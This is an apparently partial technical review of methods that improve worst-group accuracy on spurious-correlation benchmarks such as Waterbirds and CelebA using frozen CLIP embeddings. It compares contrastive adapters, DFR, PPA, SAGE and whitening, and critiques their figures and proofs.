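The quality of the embeddings also matters. With the larger ViT-L/14, the linear probe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.7% to 65.9%, but still lowered it on CelebA, from 62.1% to 28.3%.

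A linear probe is expressive enough for these tasks. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on groups they inferred from another classifier's mistakes. Using CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings, it reached 84.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 91.1% on the worst CelebA group. The embeddings already contained the information needed to classify these groups, but ordinary ERM failed to use it.

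The plain adapter may also fail less severely on CelebA than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues report 60.6% for an ERM adapter on the same task, although theirs transforms the class embeddings as well as the image embeddings.

### Groups of one class that lie far apart

Zhang and Ré explain these failures by distances in the embedding space. If a class has high average accuracy but one of its groups does badly, most of its images lie near the right class embedding and the images of that group lie elsewhere. An adapter should bring the stragglers in. Ordinary adapter training tries to do this with the cross-entropy loss

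ℓ_CE(u) = −log [ exp( f(u)·v_y / τ ) / Σ_c exp( f(u)·v_c / τ ) ]

where f(u) is the adapted embedding of an image, scaled to length 1, v_y is the embedding of its correct class, and the sum runs over all classes. The loss falls as the image moves towards its own class embedding and away from the others.

This loss has little effect on an image that is already classified correctly by a small margin. With two classes and CLIP's temperature of 0.01, an image whose similarity to the right class is only 0.05 higher than to the wrong one has a loss of just 0.007. Two images of the same class can therefore both have a low loss even when their embeddings are far apart. If one of them belongs to a rare group, a new image from that group may easily be misclassified.

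To measure the distance between groups, Zhang and Ré borrow the alignment loss from an earlier method for training whole networks, which Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) describe in *Correct-N-Contrast*. For two groups G and G′ of the same class, it is the average distance between their embeddings:

L_align(G, G′) = 1/(|G||G′|) · Σ ‖ f(x) − f(x′) ‖

The sum runs over every pair with x in G and x′ in G′. In one experiment, the team trained networks on coloured digits. As they increased the share of training images in which the colour matched the digit, worst-group accuracy fell and the alignment loss grew.

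Zhang and Ré also found that, across CLIP models, worst-group accuracy was higher when groups of the same class were closer together. On CelebA, the plain adapter didn't bring them closer. These are correlations, and distance alone doesn't make a prediction wrong, since two groups can be far apart and both still be nearest to the right class embedding.

A separate test in Zhang and Ré's appendix fits the diagnosis. They classified test images by their nearest neighbours among the training images, without any training. On CelebA this gave 91.1% average accuracy but only 19.4% on the worst group. A blond man's neighbours are mostly people who aren't blond, at least in part because non-blond men outnumber blond men by almost 50 to 1 in the training set. On Living-17, which is balanced, the same method reached 64.0%.

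### Adding a loss between images

The contrastive adapter has the same two-layer form as the plain adapter. Zhang and Ré set the hidden width to 128 for most image datasets and to 512 for the satellite images and the two text datasets. They also add a batch normalization layer, which rescales the values within each batch.

What changes is the training. Besides the cross-entropy loss, which compares images with classes, the adapter minimizes a contrastive loss that compares images with one another:

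ℓ_con(u) = −(1/P) Σ_p log [ exp( f(u)·f(p) / τ ) / ( exp( f(u)·f(p) / τ ) + Σ_m exp( f(u)·f(m) / τ ) ) ]

Here u is the anchor image, the P images p are its positives, from the same class as the anchor, and the images m are its negatives, from other classes. The temperature for this loss is 0.1.

Suppose a hypothetical anchor has similarity 0.3 to its one positive and 0.6 and 0.5 to its two negatives. Dividing by the temperature, 0.1, gives 3, 6 and 5, whose exponentials are 20.1, 403.4 and 148.4. The loss is −log(20.1 / 571.9), or about 3.35. If training raises the positive's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the negatives' to 0.2 and 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.003.

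The choice of negatives matters because distant images of other classes have almost no influence on the adapter. In this example, a negative at similarity −0.2 would add only 0.14 to the denominator, compared with 403.4 for the one at 0.6. A batch full of distant negatives would therefore waste most of the computation.

The contrastive loss is not enough on its own. It pulls the images of a class together but does not necessarily place them near the right class embedding, which the classifier uses for its predictions. When Zhang and Ré removed the cross-entropy loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 23.1% to 82.4% across five CLIP models and varied widely between training runs. With both losses, it was between 80.7% and 86.9%.

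### Choosing which images to compare

Ideally, each anchor and its positives would come from different groups of one class, such as a waterbird on land and waterbirds on water. Without group labels for the training images, Zhang and Ré use the mistakes of an untrained classifier as a substitute. If the classifier relies on backgrounds, the waterbirds it gets wrong are mostly on land, and those it gets right are mostly on water. The procedure is:

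1. Give every training image an initial prediction, for example the zero-shot label.
2. Make each wrongly predicted image an anchor.
3. Draw the anchor's positives at random from the correctly predicted images of its class.
4. Find the images of other classes whose original embeddings are nearest to the anchor's, and draw the negatives from these.
5. For the cross-entropy loss, repeat the wrongly predicted images of each class until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones.
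6. In each training step, update the adapter with the contrastive loss on one batch of anchors, positives and negatives, and with the cross-entropy loss on a batch from the rebalanced set.

For example, if a class has 900 correct and 100 wrong predictions, step 5 makes each misclassified image appear about nine times. This prevents the cross-entropy loss from reversing the effect of the contrastive loss.

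(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix requires only that a positive be correctly predicted and that its prediction differ from the anchor's. With two classes this guarantees that both belong to the same class, but with 17 it doesn't, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the description in the text.)

*Correct-N-Contrast* uses the same idea but trains a full network by ERM to find the mistakes, then trains a second network with the contrastive loss. The adapter version gets its initial predictions from embeddings that the user needs anyway.

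For Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17, each anchor has 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives, with the negatives drawn from the 4,096 nearest images of other classes. On Waterbirds, this limit excludes no images, because the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Any benefit from the sampling on this benchmark must therefore come from the anchors, the positives and the repetition of mistakes. Large batches don't seem essential, because adapters trained with one positive and one negative per anchor still did much better than zero-shot classification.

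Zhu and colleagues tested how well zero-shot mistakes identify a rare group, using CLIP's ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds training images. The model misclassified 46.4% of the images in the worst group, and those errors made up 15.6% of all its mistakes.

The second figure looks worse than it is, because landbirds on water are also rare and make useful anchors too. If the classifier failed on exactly the two rare groups, 56 of its 240 mistakes, or 23%, would be waterbirds on land. The first figure is the more serious limitation. It is the zero-shot error rate on the worst group, so the better a model already does on a group, the fewer of that group's images become anchors.

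This would be an obstacle on CelebA. Zero-shot accuracy on the worst group is 74.0%, so no group has an error rate above 26%, and zero-shot mistakes would probably turn at most about a quarter of the blond men into anchors.

For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré got the initial predictions by sorting the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the class embeddings. These clusters may follow gender or background more closely than zero-shot labels do, which would make their mistakes more useful for finding the rare groups. The 46.4% that Zhu and colleagues measured therefore may not apply to the published Waterbirds result.

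Zhang and Ré used worst-group accuracy on validation images to choose between clusters and zero-shot labels, to choose the other settings, and to decide when to stop training. The method needs no group labels for training images, but someone still has to know what the groups are and label the validation images by group.

### Results against other methods for frozen embeddings

Zhang and Ré compare their adapter with two methods designed for related problems. One is WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). It averages the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, to preserve accuracy under dataset-level shifts. For a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, this is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores.

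*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network by ERM and then trains a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Zhang and Ré adapt DFR to their setting by using correctly and wrongly predicted images as the groups. They balance the groups by either dropping images (subsampling) or repeating them (upsampling).

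The table again gives worst-group and average accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, WiSE-FT | 49.8 / 91.0 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 58.2 / 79.1 |
| ResNet-50, DFR, subsampling | 63.9 / 91.8 | 76.9 / 92.5 | 46.7 / 89.4 | 45.0 / 75.0 |
| ResNet-50, DFR, upsampling | 51.3 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 44.0 / 86.4 | 38.5 / 77.9 |
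| ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 62.0 / 90.9 | 60.7 / 80.9 |
| ViT-L/14, linear probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 87.5 / 96.1 |
| ViT-L/14, plain adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 | 82.8 / 98.2 | 87.0 / 96.9 |
| ViT-L/14, WiSE-FT | 65.9 / 97.6 | 80.0 / 87.4 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 87.5 / 97.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DFR, subsampling | 51.9 / 95.7 | 76.3 / 92.1 | 84.0 / 98.5 | 85.5 / 96.6 |
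| ViT-L/14, DFR, upsampling | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 | 78.7 / 97.3 | 72.5 / 93.8 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 | 80.0 / 97.5 | 82.2 / 96.1 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy is higher than that of the next best method, WiSE-FT, by 12.4 points with the ResNet-50 and 4.1 points with the ViT-L/14. Most of this lead comes from Waterbirds. On CelebA, the adapter's 90.0% with the ResNet-50 is practically tied with DFR's 89.6%, since both figures vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points between training runs.

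The plain adapter outperforms the contrastive adapter on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. With the ResNet-50, it scores 70.7% against 62.0% on Living-17 and 68.8% against 60.7% on CIFAR-10.02. With the ViT-L/14, even the linear probe outperforms the contrastive adapter on both datasets.

WiSE-FT often ended up using one model instead of an average of two. Zhang and Ré chose α from eleven values between 0 and 1 by validation accuracy, and in three of the eight cases in the table, WiSE-FT's scores are identical to the linear probe's, as they would be at α = 1. For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, its scores match the higher of the paper's two zero-shot results, so that result may come from a better prompt. The contrastive adapter still improves on the higher result by a large margin, 34 points, compared with 47 over the lower one.

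DFR was at a disadvantage too, because Kirichenko and colleagues designed it for a dataset with known groups. They trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 on each task, then retrained the last layer on group-balanced validation images, and reached worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. They argue that anyone who has group labels for validation should use them to train a better model, not just to choose settings. The argument also applies to contrastive adapters, because they need the same labels.

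The reason DFR works also supports repairing a model from its embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds and measured 73.8% worst-group accuracy. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

### Where the contrastive adapter helps

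The contrastive adapter improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot classification by 8.5 to 56.0 points across all nine of Zhang and Ré's benchmarks. Comparing it with the plain adapter is more useful for judging when the extra training is worthwhile.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Plain adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6 | 60.8 | 83.7 |
| CelebA | 74.0 | 36.1 | 90.0 |
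| CivilComments (text) | 16.0 | 32.1 | 50.1 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 79.4 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 6.0 | 61.3 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | 31.4 | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| WILDS satellite images | 10.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 |

The contrastive adapter clearly outperforms the plain adapter on the three benchmarks with a spurious attribute, and the two are nearly tied on the Amazon reviews. The plain adapter does better on the other five. Because the validation set already has group labels, a user can train both and keep whichever does better on the worst group. With the ResNet-50, choosing the better adapter for each dataset in the main comparison would raise the average worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 78.3%.

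Improving worst-group accuracy can lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter's average accuracy is 89.4%, below both the plain adapter's 96.0% and the zero-shot 92.2%. On CivilComments, the gap between worst-group and average accuracy shrank from 58.8 points to 4.1, but average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 54.2%. The resulting classifier is hardly usable because it is little better than guessing between two classes.

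Zhang and Ré trained ResNet-50 adapters with only the contrastive loss or only the special sampling, to separate their effects. When they left out the special sampling, they drew training images at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain adapter) | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Sampling only | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
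| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Both | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

On CelebA, the sampling alone accounts for most of the improvement. Repeating the wrongly predicted images raises worst-group accuracy from 36.1% to 84.5%, and the contrastive loss adds 5.5 points. On Waterbirds, the sampling hurts by itself and helps only when combined with the contrastive loss. On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, both changes lower accuracy, and the sampling causes most of the drop. A plausible reason is that the wrongly predicted images in these datasets are more often difficult images than members of a neglected group, so repeating them distorts the training set without correcting an imbalance.

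The gains on Waterbirds hold across several pretrained models. Zhang and Ré trained contrastive adapters for five other versions of CLIP and CLOOB, and each time worst-group accuracy rose from below 50% to between 80.7% and 85.8%.

Another team got weaker results from the method. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports worst-group accuracies of 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA for a contrastive adapter on CLIP's ResNet-50, where the original paper reported 83.7% and 90.0%. With a vision transformer, the figures are 86.1% and 76.1%, compared with 86.9% and 84.6% in the original. Different batch sizes or initial predictions could explain the differences. All four of the newer figures are still above those for ERM in the same comparison, three of them well above and the fourth, on CelebA with the ResNet-50, by 11 points. The size of the improvement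 apparently depends on details of the setup.

### Training with fewer weights and fewer images

When Zhang and Ré published their method, the standard remedy for poor worst-group accuracy was to retrain the whole network. They compared their adapters with published results from methods that update all of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Trained weights | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
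|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 25,557,032 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 25,557,032 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 25,557,032 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Contrastive adapter, CLIP ResNet-50 | 263,424 | 83.7 | 90.0 |
| Contrastive adapter, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 197,632 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

Just Train Twice trains a network, gives more weight to the images the network misclassifies, and trains again. Spread Spurious Attribute uses a small set of group labels to predict the groups of the remaining images before training the final network.

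The adapters come close to the best results with about 1% as many trained weights, but neither does so on both datasets. The ResNet-50 adapter is 5.3 points behind the best result on Waterbirds, and the ViT-L/14 adapter is 5.2 points behind on CelebA.

The 1% is relative to the size of the ResNet-50 that the other methods retrain. The adapters are 0.1% to 0.3% of the size of the frozen CLIP models, but CLIP must still process every image that the adapter classifies. The adapters mainly reduce the computation needed for training. On one NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor from 2016, 100 passes through the Waterbirds embeddings took about half an hour. The comparison also mixes two kinds of pretraining, since the adapters build on CLIP and the other methods start from models pretrained on ImageNet.

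This difference probably matters even more when labelled images are scarce. Zhang and Ré reduced the Waterbirds training set to 100 images while keeping the group proportions, which left one image in the smallest group. The contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was 42.6 points higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained with Spread Spurious Attribute. With 250 images, the lead was 25.9 points.

They also report that, with 100 images, the adapter was 20.8 points above zero-shot classification and the retrained ResNet-50 was 17.6 points below it. Those figures imply a lead of 38.4 points, not 42.6, so at least one of the numbers must be slightly off or refer to a different baseline. The lead is large either way, but it doesn't show that the contrastive loss uses scarce data well, because fine-tuning 25 million weights on 100 images is hard for any method. A linear probe or a plain adapter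 trained on the same 100 CLIP embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

### What the alignment bound guarantees

Zhang and Ré give a theoretical reason for pulling groups together, which they take from *Correct-N-Contrast*. For a class y, let L_wg(y) be the loss on its worst group and L_avg(y) its average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images,

L_wg(y) − L_avg(y) ≤ B·C₁·L_align(y) + max_g C₂ √( 8 log(k/δ) / n_g )

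L_align(y) is the largest alignment loss between any two groups of the class, k is the number of groups in the class, and n_g is the number of training images in group g. B is an upper limit on the size (the spectral norm) of the last layer's weight matrix, and C₂ is an upper limit on the loss.

C₁ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the class scores. Moving the scores by some distance changes the loss by at most C₁ times that distance.

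If two embeddings are a distance d apart, the last layer gives them scores that differ by at most B·d, so their losses differ by at most C₁·B·d. Two groups whose embeddings are close on average must therefore have similar average losses, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for the training images being only a sample of each group.

The second term is large for a rare group. With two groups per class and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73·C₂ for the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss can't exceed C₂, so the bound is weak even if the two groups coincide. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the term is 0.15·C₂. With one image in the smallest group, as in the 100-image test, it is 5.4·C₂, so the bound holds for any classifier.

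The first term isn't small for these adapters either. Their last layer consists of the class embeddings divided by the temperature of 0.01, so B is at least 100. An average distance of 0.1 between two groups then adds at least 10·C₁ to the bound. The theorem explains why bringing groups together should help, but it doesn't give a useful limit on the gap in these experiments.

It also limits only the gap. Moving every image to the same point would reduce the alignment loss to zero but make the classifier useless, which is another reason to keep the cross-entropy loss.

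Zhang and Ré connect the bound to the small size of their adapters. They write that the bound grows with the Lipschitz constant of the neural network, which tends to be higher for larger networks, and they estimate the constant of a trained adapter at 29.3. In the theorem, however, C₁ is a property of the loss function and B is a property of the last layer, and neither depends on the size of the network below that layer. The adapter's own Lipschitz constant limits how far apart it can move two similar images, so a new image that resembles a training image should end up near it. A low constant may therefore help the adapter generalize from few examples, but the alignment bound doesn't prove this.

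### Information that the embedding lacks

An adapter receives only the embedding, so if CLIP gives two images of different classes the same embedding, every adapter will give them the same output, whatever loss it was trained with. If the embeddings differ only slightly, the adapter has to magnify that difference, and it will also magnify any noise of the same size. Zhang and Ré expect this problem when the task's images are very different from those used in pretraining, and they accept that such tasks may still require fine-tuning.

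On the satellite images, none of the methods that Zhang and Ré tested on CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings exceeded 41.3% accuracy in the worst region. The embeddings may lack the information needed for higher accuracy, or a better classifier might achieve it with the same embeddings.

Better training did help on the chest X-rays that You and colleagues tested. With a vision transformer, the contrastive adapter reached 49.6% accuracy on the worst group, while DFR, which retrains only the last layer but uses group labels, reached 68.1%. At least part of the adapter's shortfall came from training without group labels.

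## Later methods for group robustness with little or no retraining

A contrastive adapter needs a frozen model's embeddings, class labels for the training images and group labels for the validation images. Some later methods need only prompts, others use the same labelled images differently, and one retrains the encoder. Most still use worst-group accuracy on validation images to choose their settings, so "without group labels" usually means only that the training images have no group labels.

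### Choosing the prompt

A user with no labelled images can still change the prompts. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, choose a prompt separately for each image from 80 general templates. For each template j they compute a separation score

σⱼ = maxᵢ cos(v, uᵢⱼ) − minᵢ cos(v, uᵢⱼ)

where v is the image embedding and uᵢⱼ is the text embedding of class i in template j. The template with the highest score then supplies the label.

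SAGE assumes that a template that separates the classes widely relies less on spurious attributes. But its score doesn't depend on which class is correct. Suppose that, for a waterbird on land, one template gives similarities of 0.25 to "waterbird" and 0.24 to "landbird", while another gives 0.21 and 0.27. SAGE would choose the second template, because its score is 0.06 rather than 0.01, and get the image wrong. The theory behind the method doesn't rule this out. Its theorem describes a biased model that gives the wrong class a much higher probability than the right one, which is a large separation. But Ye and colleagues then argue that biased templates make the two probabilities nearly equal.

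Averaged over five models, including three versions of CLIP, SAGE raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA, and average accuracy rose too. The Waterbirds result is still worse than guessing between two classes. Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline prompt. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 27.6% with the baseline prompt, 39.6% with a random template and 47.8% with SAGE. With the ResNet-50, a random template (45.8%) and an average over all 80 templates (48.4%) both did better than SAGE (41.3%).

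Other prompt-only methods use the name of the spurious attribute. RoboShot uses a language model to suggest such attributes and adjusts the image embeddings accordingly. TIE* uses prompts about the attribute to predict its value for each image, then removes its influence from the embedding. On Waterbirds, average worst-group accuracy was 41.5% for RoboShot and 38.4% for TIE*, both lower than for SAGE, but the order varies by model. With ViT-B/32, TIE* reached 55.8% and SAGE 46.0%.

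Orth-Cali removes the attribute's direction from the class embeddings instead. In tests by Zhu and colleagues with the ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 54.2% to 74.0% but lowered average accuracy from 92.4% to 78.7%. Knowing the attribute can therefore improve worst-group accuracy more than choosing a better template does.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Like the contrastive adapter, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), by Zhu and colleagues, uses class labels to find a classifier's mistakes and looks for neglected groups among them. PPA first deliberately builds a classifier that relies heavily on the spurious attribute, because the mistakes of such a classifier are the most informative.

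**Project.** Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the class embeddings from the text encoder. The projection

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

removes the part of an image embedding that lies along the class embeddings. On Waterbirds this removes two directions out of 1,024. PPA then trains a linear classifier on what remains, with a correction for unequal class sizes.

A result for linear regression explains why this classifier should rely more on the background. If γ is the weight of the spurious feature before the projection, its weight afterwards is

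γ′ = γ + (r_s · r_o) / (r_s · r_s)

Here r_o is the removed class information's contribution to the prediction, and r_s is the spurious feature, each after subtracting the part the remaining features can predict. In the simplest case, the removed information is the label itself, coded as 1 or −1, and no other class information remains. Before the projection, the regression uses only the label, so γ is 0. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of images, γ′ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

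The projection step relies on the class embeddings describing the birds rather than their backgrounds. Setlur and colleagues' analysis gives reason to doubt this, because contrastive pretraining can give "waterbird" and "water" similar embeddings, in which case removing one would remove much of the other.

**Probe.** Within each class, PPA puts the images that the biased classifier gets right in one group and those it gets wrong in another. It then trains a second linear classifier to predict the group, with the loss

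ℓ(g) = −log [ exp(h_g + τ log β_g) / Σₖ exp(hₖ + τ log βₖ) ]

where h_g is the score for the image's inferred group, β_g is that group's share of the training images, and τ is a constant near 1. The added term handicaps rare groups during training, so the classifier has to learn higher scores for them. With the true Waterbirds groups and τ = 1, the score for "waterbird on land" would have to be 4.1 higher than the score for "landbird on land" just to draw level, since log(3,498/56) is 4.1. The handicap applies only during training, so rare groups keep their higher scores at test time.

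**Aggregate.** Finally, PPA adds up the weight vectors of each class's groups. This gives an ordinary linear classifier with one vector per class, so classifying a new image doesn't require predicting its group. With the ResNet-50 and two classes, PPA trains only 4,096 weights for the four groups.

Zhu and colleagues try to prove that this classifier minimizes the error averaged equally over groups, but the last step of their proof is wrong. The optimal rule chooses the class whose groups have the largest sum of exp(h_g − log β_g), but they replace each exponential with its exponent. Suppose one class has groups with corrected scores of 3 and −3, and the other has groups with scores of 1 and 1. The exponentials add up to 20.1 and 5.4, so the first class should be chosen, but the scores add up to 0 and 2, which favours the second. Even a correct proof would apply only to the average error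 over groups, not to the error on the worst group.

A simpler explanation for why adding the vectors works is that the background cancels out. The vector for "waterbird on land" should give land a positive weight, and the vector for "waterbird on water" should give it a negative weight, so their sum depends mostly on the bird.

### Finding the group and using it

Zhu and colleagues' figures for zero-shot mistakes come from a comparison of how well three methods find the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. Recall is the share of these 56 images that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are among the 56.

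| Source of the flagged images | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot mistakes, as in the contrastive adapter | 46.4 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6 | 24.1 |
| PPA | 80.4 | 44.3 |

The recall figures correspond to 26, 44 and 45 images. PPA finds only one more image than Just Train Twice, but it flags about 102 images instead of 183.

Accuracy on the worst group depends on more than finding its images. Just Train Twice and PPA found almost the same number of them, but with the same ResNet-50, Just Train Twice reached 61.7% worst-group accuracy and PPA reached 84.3%. The contrastive adapter, which used clusters instead of zero-shot labels on Waterbirds, reached 83.7%.

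Removing parts of PPA shows where its gains come from. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Projection, no correction for group size | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Correction, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Correction with true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The correction accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds, while both parts are needed on CelebA. Inferred groups work nearly as well as true ones on these benchmarks. Training more weights also adds little. PPA with full fine-tuning reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA.

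These scores depend on validation group labels, which Zhu and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. Fixing τ at 1 instead of tuning it lowers the Waterbirds score only to 82.7%. They also tested PPA on BAR, a dataset of six actions, each shown mostly in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. BAR has no validation set, so they used the model from the end of training. With the ResNet-50, PPA reached 76.8%, well above the linear probe's 54.9% but only 2.4 points above zero-shot classification.

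### Other methods that use class labels

Representation calibration, from You and colleagues (2024), changes the embeddings instead of correcting a classifier for group size. It uses the pretrained model to select a calibration set of training images, then trains the final projection layer of the image encoder with a contrastive loss that pulls the embeddings of these images towards the centre of their class and away from other classes. Because it trains that layer, the method can't be used with a service that returns only embeddings. It also assumes that one centre can represent a class, which is more plausible for blond hair than for a class of apes containing both gibbons and gorillas.

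Whitening changes the embeddings without training the encoder. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the usual penalty on large weights, which favours features that vary a lot. If λₖ is the variance of the embeddings along direction k, and vₖ is the classifier's weight after rescaling that direction to variance 1, the penalty is proportional to

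Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

To produce the same effect, a direction with variance 100 incurs a hundredth of the weight penalty of a direction with variance 1. If backgrounds vary more than birds in the embeddings, a linear probe will tend to rely on backgrounds. Whitening rotates and rescales the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This would also amplify noise in directions with almost no variance, so the team uses a covariance estimate that limits the amplification.

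The method requires no knowledge of the spurious attribute and no group labels, even for validation. Holstege and colleagues chose the penalty strength by accuracy averaged over classes. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the text benchmark where negation words are the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suggest this is because negation may not be a high-variance feature. They fine-tuned the image encoders on each dataset before whitening, so the gains may differ for frozen CLIP.

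Whitening removes the preference for features with a large scale, but not the preference for features with little noise. In the team's synthetic example, the bird and background features are equally noisy, and the background matches the label 90% of the time. Under their theorem, the bird has about 46 times as much influence as the background. The invented numbers used earlier with Setlur and colleagues' model were for a noisy bird feature and a noise-free background that match 95% of the time. For these numbers, the same calculation gives the background almost five times as much influence as the bird.

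Rank-constrained adaptation starts from a trained classifier and restricts how far its decision rule can change. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, call their version MARLA. It works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and keep the other 20% for the correction.
2. Give each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the true label.
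3. Find the k directions along which the weighted embeddings vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the class scores that uses only these directions.

With γ = 4, for instance, an image whose true label gets a probability of 5% counts about 37 times as much as one at 95%. The corrected scores are

f(x) + AᵀVᵀe(x)

where f(x) are the original scores, e(x) is the embedding, V holds the k directions, and A is the only part that the last step trains.

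The method assumes that the errors concentrate in a few directions and that the embedding contains the information needed to fix them. On Waterbirds, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 82.8% with almost no change in the average. An unrestricted version of the correction reached only 82.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, so the restriction helps. The correction takes little compute, but it requires a network already fully trained on the task.

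### What group labels add

The table compares methods on two frozen CLIP encoders. It lists worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, both in percent. The SAGE figures come from Ye and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhu and colleagues, who took some of them from earlier papers.

| Method | Information used beyond class names | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
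|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 54.2 / 92.4 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 26.5 / 88.2 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| SAGE | 80 templates | 41.3 / 91.5 | 77.5 / 82.2 | 47.8 / 90.2 | 83.9 / 85.7 |
| Orth-Cali | name of the attribute | 74.0 / 78.7 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | class labels | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
| Representation calibration | class labels | 76.9 / 77.6 | 73.7 / 81.1 | 88.2 / 96.8 | 84.8 / 87.8 |
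| PPA | class labels | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| DFR | group labels | 73.2 / 83.8 | 80.0 / 92.8 | 89.7 / 97.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 |
| Group DRO | group labels | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 90.8 / 96.4 | 88.3 / 91.2 |

The methods that need only class labels also used group labels for validation.

The SAGE row is hard to compare with the others because the prompts differ. The zero-shot worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on CelebA is 27.0% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 62.1% in Zhang and Ré's, and 74.0% in Ye and colleagues'. This 47-point spread is larger than most of the gains reported for these methods.

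Zhu and colleagues treat representation calibration as the previous best method and report that PPA beats it by 7.4 and 17.4 points with the ResNet-50. But the contrastive adapter is only 0.6 and 1.1 points behind PPA. PPA has a clearer lead over the adapter on CelebA with the ViT-L/14 and on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs indoors and outdoors. On MetaShift with the ResNet-50, PPA scores 90.8%, against 77.9% for the contrastive adapter and 86.2% for zero-shot classification.

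Whether representation calibration or the contrastive adapter does better depends on who trained the adapter. With the ResNet-50, the adapter is ahead on both datasets according to the original figures in the table, but behind according to the weaker results You and colleagues got for it.

Training with group labels helps less than one might expect. With the ResNet-50, Group DRO does worse than PPA on both datasets, even though it uses the true group labels and PPA does not. PPA improves slightly when given the labels, so they can't be the cause, and the difference probably lies in the loss and its tuning. With the ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, however, both methods that use group labels do better than every method that doesn't.

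### Retraining the encoder on new backgrounds

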